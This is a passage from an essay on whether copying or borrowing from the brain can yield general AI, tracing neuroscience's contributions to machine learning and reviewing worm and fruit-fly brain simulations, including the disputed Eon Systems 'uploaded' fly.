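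They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. The data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

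Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and *ε*(*n*) is the small margin by which the program must beat it. The method is allowed to fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program is not negligible. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with *n*, reaching around 10⁹⁰ at 300 bits, which is about enough to store 38 letters of plain text.

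The proof works by contradiction. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved the intractability of an artificial puzzle, which van Rooij and colleagues name Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples from some source and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the source perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the examples from the puzzle, test the program it produced on new examples, repeat this many times and keep the best result. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does. The fast learning method would then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so there can be no such method. (Like other results of this kind, the proof relies on the standard but unproved assumption that the hardest problems in a large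 class known as NP have no fast solution.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can be at most a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails careful ones.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof assumes a method that can learn from human behavior, but gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that scramble their outputs like a secret code. A method could learn how people behave without being able to break codes. The contradiction arises only for a method that can learn from every such source, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that.

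Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Replacing "human behavior" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, leaves the mathematics unchanged and seems to prove that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks have been learning to do this since 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium gray. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure and some networks have a design that suits it. Human behavior also has structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of the game.

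The criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it doesn't establish that machines can learn human behavior efficiently, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Repairing the proof would require describing human behavior mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. Even the way people carry out complicated algorithms by hand may not be hard to learn, because they usually write down the intermediate steps, which would make the learning easier, and computer code for most of those algorithms probably already exists.

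Even a repaired proof would do little to weaken the emulation argument. Dr. Ingenia can learn about the mind only from records of human behavior. A team that emulates a brain also has the brain itself, so it copies the mechanism instead of inferring it from behavior. The theorem also concerns human-likeness rather than ability. By its standard, a system that solved problems no person could solve would fail wherever its answers differed from a human's, but most definitions of AGI would count those answers as successes.

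### From an exact copy to borrowed principles

None of the objections refutes the argument that a sufficiently exact copy of a brain would be generally intelligent. It is uncertain whether a manageable level of detail would be enough and whether anyone can obtain the necessary data. Even if both are possible, the argument does not support the conclusion that research borrowing some of the brain's principles will lead to AGI.

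An exact copy of the brain would work even if its makers did not know which features produce intelligence, because it would contain all of them. A researcher who copies only spikes, or only the wiring pattern of the visual cortex, loses that guarantee and needs another reason to think the chosen feature is important. The feature might just save energy or compensate for slow, unreliable cells, and so be of no use to a computer.

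A system with half of the brain's principles would not necessarily have half of its intelligence. In Jonas and Kording's processor, losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, so a copy with 99% of the parts could easily fail to run anything. Brains tolerate damage much better, and people often recover abilities after an injury. But an injured brain still has nearly all of its original design, whereas a spiking network on a chip has only a few of that design's features.

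Chalmers's second argument is that because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. That argument would support artificial evolution or machine learning just as well as anything modeled on neurons. He leaves all these routes open, but considers emulation on its own a poor way to get beyond the human level, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

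Partial copies could still be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom expect incomplete results from brain emulation to help with tasks such as pattern recognition, and Chalmers suggests that brain simulations might teach researchers how thinking works. Both are claims about what researchers will discover, and the fact that the brain is physical does not guarantee any discovery. If a rule for strengthening synapses lets an artificial network learn new tasks without losing old ones, that is an equally good reason to use the rule whether it came from neuroscience or statistics.

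## What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

AI researchers have borrowed some of the brain's principles for about 80 years, though doing so doesn't guarantee success. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) trace the two main branches of modern AI to neuroscience, whose ideas they expect to become "increasingly indispensable". *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an April 2026 position paper by Zador, Fellous and colleagues, opens with the claim that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) reviewed the standard examples and concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

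The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree about what counts as inspiration. A finding about the brain can supply an algorithm or just encourage someone already working on one. To support the case for further brain research, a finding should have come before the algorithm and supplied something that made it work.

### Artificial neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical device. In modern notation, a unit with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ outputs 1 if

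*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *θ*

and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold *θ* of 2, the unit computes "and", because both inputs have to be on. Lowering the threshold to 1 turns it into "or". In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt turned this model into a machine that learned by adjusting its weights after mistakes.

Every large language model still stores what it has learned in the strengths of connections between simple units. Even the design of the ordinary digital computer drew partly on McCulloch and Pitts's paper. It was the only work John von Neumann cited in the 49-page report that set out the design in 1945, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay otherwise skeptical of AI's need for neuroscience.

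The largest known contribution of neuroscience to AI is the idea of computing with a mass of connected, adjustable elements. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and a leading advocate of "NeuroAI", says in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024) that people might never have thought of this without an abstract picture of the brain. That seems plausible, though it can't be tested.

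Backpropagation is the method that trains these networks. It measures the error in a network's output, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what this meant for understanding intelligence. But the use of the chain rule did not come from a discovery about neurons, and neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does anything similar.

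### Convolutional networks

Advocates of NeuroAI usually cite computer vision next. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells", which each respond to light in one small part of the visual field and are inhibited by light just beside it, and "complex cells", which respond to a similar pattern over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima arranged artificial versions of both in alternating layers and called the network the neocognitron. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Such networks, called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision as computers became more powerful and datasets larger.

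A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. In a 100-by-100-pixel image, for example, a unit at each position might take input from a 5-by-5 patch. All the units share one set of 25 weights. If each had its own, the layer would have to learn 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 weights.

Gershman compared this design with what Hubel and Wiesel had reported. Sharing weights made the networks practical to train, but it contradicted the biology from the start. It assumes that the receptive fields in a layer are shifted copies of one another. In the cat, some fields had a long, narrow center and others a large one, many were lopsided, and their widths ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. The area of sharpest human vision, by comparison, covers about one degree. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that the fields get larger away from the center of gaze.

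This weakens the example but does not invalidate it, because Fukushima did take a fairly specific plan from the cortex, in which local detectors feed into units that tolerate shifts in position. Copying the cat's visual system more faithfully would probably have produced something worse. The findings were two decades old when Fukushima used them. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that too few people knew both fields, and that training more of them would shorten such delays.

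### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions lead to reward. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed methods that learn from changes in the system's own predictions. In temporal-difference learning, *V*(*s*) is the total future reward that the system expects in situation *s*. When it moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it computes an error:

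*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than expected, so the system raises *V*(*s*).

This explains a result in animal psychology. A dog that has learned that a bell means food also learns to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if the light never comes with food. Say the bell has a value of 1, the light starts at 0 and *γ* is 0.9. When the bell follows the light, *δ* = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the light gains value from the bell alone.

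Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) later showed that dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys behaved like *δ*, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. At first, the neurons fired when the monkeys received juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

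The algorithm therefore went from computer science to neuroscience. Starkweather and Uchida write that the theory "was born in computer science", though it shares an older idea from psychology, that animals learn when outcomes differ from what they expected. In Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, Sutton calls the match with dopamine the biggest interaction ever between engineering and biology. Zador and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that Sutton and Barto had formalized the signal independently. Two sentences later, they contradict this by describing every example on their list, including dopamine, as an insight extracted from a neuroscience finding and then engineered into an algorithm.

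How much studies of animal behavior influenced reinforcement learning is less clear. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, describes reinforcement learning as partly inspired by neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues consider temporal-difference learning "inextricably intertwined" with conditioning experiments. Gershman tests this by comparing Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with their 1990 chapter. Both drew on largely the same data, but only the chapter uses the temporal-difference algorithm. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, Sutton and Barto worked out the structure of the engineering problem. However, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) dates the breakthrough to 1981, so Gershman's argument depends partly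 on how much of the later algorithm the early model already contained.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues explicitly include psychology. By that definition, reinforcement learning does draw on neuroscience, but specifically on the work of people who observed animals learning. This gives little support to strong brain-inspired AI, which depends on finding out what neurons compute.

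Distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of rewards it might get instead of only the average, also became popular in deep learning first. Researchers later proposed, in 2020, that dopamine neurons do something similar, as Jensen (2023) recounts in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*.

### Experience replay and protected synapses

DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Successive frames of a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order tends to become unstable. So DeepMind's engineers had it store its experiences and train on random samples of them, a technique known as experience replay.

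Hassabis and colleagues say that neuroscience directly inspired experience replay. According to the theory they cite, the hippocampus records new events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly without overwriting what it already knows. They call the network's store of experiences "a very primitive hippocampus". But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already published experience replay, under that name, in 1992, three years before the main statement of the hippocampal theory. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind when they adopted the method, but inventing it did not require the theory.

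Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a better case of an idea that started in the brain. Imaging studies had found that when an animal learns a task, some of the strengthened synapses become harder to change, which seems to protect the skill. The algorithm does something comparable to a network that has learned one task and is starting a second. It minimizes

*L*(*θ*) = *L*₂(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ′)²

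where *L*₂ is the error on the second task, *θ*ᵢ′ is the value that weight *i* had after the first task, and *F*ᵢ measures how much the first task depends on that weight. The last term works like a set of springs, with the stiffest springs on the most important weights, and *λ* sets their overall strength.

The method reduced forgetting in DeepMind's experiments but has not solved the problem. Nine years later, Zador and colleagues still list learning after deployment among the things AI cannot do, and write that retraining a model on new material degrades what it learned before.

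### The attention mechanism

Today's language models depend much more on attention than on replay or convolution. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 for machine translation. Until then, a translation network read a whole sentence, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and produced the translation from that list. Bengio compares this to reading an entire book in French and then writing it out in English from memory.

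With attention, the network can look back. Before it produces each word, it gives every word of the original a relevance score *e*ⱼ, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors *h*ⱼ that represent the words:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ)/(exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₙ))

*c* = *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

For example, if three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The network draws mostly on the first word and a little on the others. Because the weights vary smoothly, backpropagation can adjust them.

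Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* includes the inventors' accounts of how they developed it. Bahdanau got the idea from translation exercises at school, when his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts. He called the design RNNSearch, and Bengio supplied the word "attention" late in the writing. Bengio knew of earlier vision networks that attended to parts of an image, and of older work in neuroscience, but says his insight came from how people translate. Bahdanau says that earlier cognitive science papers did not influence the work. Turing Post concludes that cognitive science and neuroscience inspired it, a stronger claim than either man's account supports.

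In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, a network made almost entirely of attention. It processes all the words of a text at once, passing information directly between them, and marks each word with its position in the sequence. The brain, by contrast, takes in speech as it arrives and holds recent sounds in its continuing activity. According to The Transmitter, neuroscientists use "attention" to mean selective control over processing, guided by expectations or will, whereas a transformer scores the relationships between words. A transformer also multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward to do with neurons, while most operations in neural networks multiply activity by stored weights.

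Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI, and attributed their success to how well they run on graphics chips. In 2022, Zador and colleagues described attention-based networks as "loosely inspired" by the brain. The 2026 paper, of which he is also the first author, describes attention in transformers as drawing on a principle of the cortex. His remark to Middlebrooks is the most accurate of the three descriptions.

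### How the leading systems of 2026 work

AI companies disclose few details of their best models, but the broad design is known. Nearly all of the industry's investment goes into transformers that train on enormous fixed datasets, as Zador and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The T in OpenAI's GPT stands for "transformer". Developers first train the network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful and better at solving problems.

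Language models use artificial neurons, which came from an abstract model of the brain, and reinforcement learning, which came partly from animal psychology. Backpropagation and the transformer drew little on brain research. The companies that build these models have not publicly credited the recent gains to a new discovery about neurons. If language models reach general intelligence, brain research will have contributed, mostly through findings from before 1960.

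Thinking about animals also led at least one expert to the wrong forecast. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he first used ChatGPT, he was sure no language model could be any good without grounding, the experience of the physical world that gives words their content. He had argued about this with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using such models. An early version seemed to prove his point when it could not explain what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 later explained it at length.

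### The case that neuroscience will supply the next ideas

Hassabis and colleagues give a reason to study the brain that does not depend on what AI has already taken from neuroscience. An intelligent machine could be designed in a vast number of ways, and probably very few of them work. The brain is the only design that certainly works, so it makes sense to look for others similar to it. The researchers would borrow its algorithms and overall organization but ignore its biological hardware, and they treat resemblance to the brain as a guide rather than a requirement.

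Zador and colleagues argued in 2022 that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching what animals do, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be fairly small. They reason that animals have been moving through the world for over 500 million years, while language is perhaps a few hundred thousand years old. They propose replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if its dam-building were indistinguishable from a real beaver's. The proposal's 27 signatories include Bengio and LeCun, so it has support from people who built modern AI as well as from neuroscientists.

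Since then, language models have made a lot of progress in the opposite order, and are much better at mathematics than at housework. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract thought is a small addition to the skills of animals, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that physical skill needs ideas of its own.

The 2026 paper, which came out of a workshop of about 70 researchers and officials, makes that narrower claim. Zador and colleagues write that current AI handles the physical world badly, stops learning when training ends, and wastes energy and data. For each of these three gaps, they name something that brains do differently. Bodies and nervous systems evolved together, so springy tendons help control movement. The hippocampus and cortex learn at different speeds. Neurons save energy by sending pulses only when there is something to transmit.

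The gaps are real, although "cannot interact with the physical world" is too strong, since the industry's robots already work in warehouses. It is uncertain whether neuroscience will fill these gaps. The paper argues that each major new architecture brought abilities that scaling the previous one had not. Even if that is true, the next architecture could come from outside neuroscience, as the transformer did. The paper also argues that neuroscience can now be much more specific than before, because researchers have mapped every connection in a fruit fly's brain and can record from tens of thousands of neurons at once.

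Gershman doubts that better data will produce computational principles. To find a principle in recordings, scientists have to know what kind of structure to look for, and historically that knowledge came from outside biology. Information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical mechanics all reached neuroscience from other fields. Jonas and Kording's experiment on a games processor supports his doubt, because complete data did not reveal how the chip worked. Similarly, according to The Transmitter, engineers know every connection and weight in ChatGPT, but this has given them no immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

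### Birds and aeroplanes

People who think AI has outgrown neuroscience often compare AI to aviation. Birds showed that flight was possible and may have inspired the first designers, but engineers don't design airliners by studying birds.

LeCun answers that aerospace engineers do study birds and get useful ideas from them, according to Zador, who relayed this to Middlebrooks without vouching for it. Zador himself argues that the comparison mistakes the goal. A Boeing 747 can carry tons of cargo thousands of miles, which no bird can do, just as computers have always been able to multiply numbers that no person could. But the goal of AGI is to match people, so in the analogy engineers are trying to build something that flies quietly through a forest, swoops down and picks a fish out of the water. He says they would do well to look very carefully at birds for that.

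This is a good reply to anyone who thinks being impressive is enough, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a bird's mechanism to have a bird's abilities. A quiet drone with rotors and a claw would have caught the fish too. Conversation was once as good an example as any of something only people could do, and transformers learned to do it without working like a brain.

The analogy with aircraft also makes the case for building AI without copying the brain look stronger than it is. Aircraft designers can leave out feathers because they have a theory of lift and drag that applies to both birds and planes. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so they can't tell in advance which features of the brain they can leave out.

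### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known sceptical reading of AI's history. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes them. He gives four examples. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

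Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can improve a program only by adding knowledge. But over a few years the amount available grows enormously, and search and learning are the methods that can use all of it. Minds are too complex to program by hand, so he would build in only the methods that discover that complexity.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts against only part of brain-inspired AI. He warns against building in the results of learning, which a team would be doing if it copied the brain's finished circuits for recognizing objects. His argument does not count against discovering how synapses change during learning, because that would provide a general method. Sutton also took a close interest in how animals learn. His examples are the cases that fit his argument, but he mentions that convolution, a built-in structure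 with roots in the visual cortex, is one of the few notions that modern vision systems kept.

Cheap computation reduces the value of anything whose main benefit is efficiency. The brain had to be economical, but an AI company can usually buy more chips. When Harvard set up an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested to its directors that if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit the institute's computers to the brain's wattage, about that of a light bulb. They did not take up the suggestion. If energy or data became the main limit on AI's progress, ideas from the brain would be worth much more.

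### Language models and brain recordings

A network can resemble the brain even if nobody designed it to. To test for this resemblance, researchers record people's brain activity while they read sentences, and feed the same sentences to a language model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the numbers inside the model, and check its predictions on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

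In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict recordings of human brain activity. The best transformers predicted almost all the variation that any model could, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, but performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The team took this as evidence that the brain, too, understands language partly by predicting what comes next.

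A later reanalysis of the same recordings, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, makes the result look much weaker. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, but the earlier method split neighboring scans between the fitting and test sets. With that split, a trivial predictor that used only the scans' closeness in time did better than the language models. When the sets were properly separated, sentence length, sentence position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the models could predict in the main dataset. A small remainder did seem to depend on context and sentence structure.

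Vision models have a similar problem. According to Gershman, even sophisticated ones predict activity in the brain's early visual areas only slightly better than an untrained network.

If language models do resemble the brain, that would count in their favor. Gershman thinks researchers should look for this kind of convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, he argues, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues likewise count such validation as one of the two benefits of neuroscience for AI. A match would also suggest that training on text leads to some of the brain's solutions by itself, which makes copying them less necessary.

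Predicting the recorded brain activity would also provide little evidence about general intelligence. The recordings concern how people process language, and Zador and colleagues cite evidence that language and reasoning depend on separate brain systems. A formula that predicts the activity doesn't show that the AI model and the brain process language in the same way.

### China's brain-inspired AI program

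China is close to a practical test, because its government has backed brain research as a route to general AI while its companies built language models. Since 2016 it has run a nationwide effort to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, which covers brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. CSET surveyed people in this program in 2020. Hannas and colleagues judged at the time that China had real advantages, including strong national commitment and the world's largest supply of laboratory primates, but they found no sign that a breakthrough to AGI was imminent.

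China's national AI plan of 2017 called for major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, and named brain-inspired computing as one of the theories to develop. China's most successful AI systems are now language models. DeepSeek-V3, which brought the company DeepSeek close to the American leaders at the end of 2024, is a transformer with 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, because a small routing network selects a few specialized subnetworks. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a very similar design. Brains also activate only some of their neurons at a time, but the companies use this arrangement to save computing power, and neither model is designed to reproduce what neurons compute. If China did achieve its breakthroughs by 2025, they came mostly from language models of this kind, which the brain-inspired program was supposed to improve on.

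Many of the country's senior scientists remain unconvinced by that approach, according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who head two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, want to improve or replace backpropagation with learning rules closer to biology. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three paths to general AI: big data, robots that learn by acting, and brain emulation. He thinks it will take a combination of them.

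Researchers who doubt language models differ on whether to copy the brain. Zeng Yi, who is building a platform for general AI out of spiking networks, comes closest to supporting it. He says "only by mirroring" the brain's structure and mechanisms can people create AI that is truly meaningful and beneficial. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University says general AI need not work like the brain, but studying the brain may inspire it. Zhang Yaqin, also at Tsinghua, wants to combine language models with knowledge of physical laws. Several of the researchers' specific criticisms soon became outdated. For example, Zhu said large models lack mathematical reasoning, but GPT-5 later received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI.

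Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese research papers on language models and general AI, reviewed 63, and picked out 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. Judging by their titles, some of the 24 are about better prompts, more efficient fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers would have little reason to work on these ways of improving language models if they thought the models were a dead end.

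Official plans support several approaches at once. In a plan Beijing's city government issued in May 2023, four of the five items on general AI technology deal with large language models. The fifth calls for "exploring new paths", including robots that learn in open environments and brain-inspired intelligence. Hannas and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a country that relies on a single approach has nothing to fall back on if that approach fails. That is a sensible reason to fund brain-inspired AI, even if it probably won't reach general intelligence first. Tang, who founded the large language model company Zhipu, hedges in the same way by recommending that researchers also study the brain.

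## How far simulations of real nervous systems have come

A working model of a complete nervous system would be the most direct test of whether copying a brain reproduces what the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to build one in five species. Wiring maps, recordings of living neurons and computer models have improved greatly since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, but no model is yet close to a faithful copy of any animal's brain.

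The table shows how far mapping and recording had come by late 2025. The last column, from Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives the largest share of an animal's neurons that researchers have recorded while telling single cells apart.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | 50% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete | 1% |
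| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | Close to 0% |

### The roundworm

Researchers spent 15 years tracing the worm's wiring by hand for a map published in 1986, which combined parts of several animals. Recording its neurons' activity is harder because the worm bends as it moves. For one of the best datasets, from 2023, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms 1.7 times a second, for 16 minutes per worm.

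OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined models of ion channels, neurons, muscles and the body. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added feedback from the body to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical. The designers adjusted the synapses until the simulated neurons were active together in roughly the same patterns as real ones. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and almost all of its other behavior, including learning, sleeping and searching for lost food.

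Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes from this history that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The history by itself is weak evidence, since few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They also describe stronger evidence, an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signal often took routes not predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

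### A fruit fly brain model, step by step

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose brain wiring has been fully mapped. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used that map to build a working model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

The connectome showed which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has. Software had also predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and Shiu and colleagues used these predictions to decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits the next one.

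They assumed the rest. Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations, whatever its shape or type:

d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*₀))/*T*

d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ/*τ*

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i* and *V*₀ is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The input *g*ᵢ fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*), and the voltage returns to rest over about 20 milliseconds (*T*). When another neuron fires, *g*ᵢ changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, rising if the other neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. With these numbers, a single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so usually several spikes have to arrive close together.

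Most of the values came from earlier studies of flies. The team chose only one, the strength of a synapse (0.275 millivolts), so that a realistic sugar signal would strongly activate MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed. The model therefore predicts which other neurons take part in the response to sugar, but not the response itself.

To check that the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

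The researchers then tested the model's predictions on living flies. They used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92, since only 14 types had any effect. More impressively, the model identified 10 of those 14 and wrongly predicted an effect for only one other type.

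The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. This was surprising because earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to mild salt. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without the large screen.

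Two of the model's errors seem to come from its simplifications. One cell type, Phantom, makes flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. The model missed this because all its neurons are silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit. It also failed on Usnea, a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that the model leaves out.

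The tests covered only a small part of what a brain does. Even a very strong sugar signal activated just 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Feeding and antenna cleaning are close to reflexes, with short paths from a sense organ to a movement. The model does not simulate hunger, memory or learning.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. The Decoder reported the company's account in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A co-founder, quoted by Futurism, attributed the behavior to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

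Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected the 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns tastes and touches into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. The team chose by hand how strongly each of those few affects speed or turning, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The simulated fly also has vision, but Eon Systems calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects what the fly does.

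Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that such a demonstration can be misleading. They attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The result walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, suspects that any random network connected to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agrees and calls the system "not a full blown copy of a fly".

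*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes neuroscientists who go further and accuse the company of gross misrepresentation. They asked, among other things, how the brain could control a body without the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed standards of success. The neuroscientists' criticism is convincing for walking, but it applies much less to the feeding and grooming circuits, which Shiu and colleagues had already tested against shuffled wiring and living flies.

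Other researchers tried in 2026 to give the wiring a larger role. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller that moves the body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses a map that includes the nerve cord, with no training. Omitting training is the right response to Brunton's experiment, because training can hide how little the connectome contributes.

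### Why a wiring map does not determine behavior

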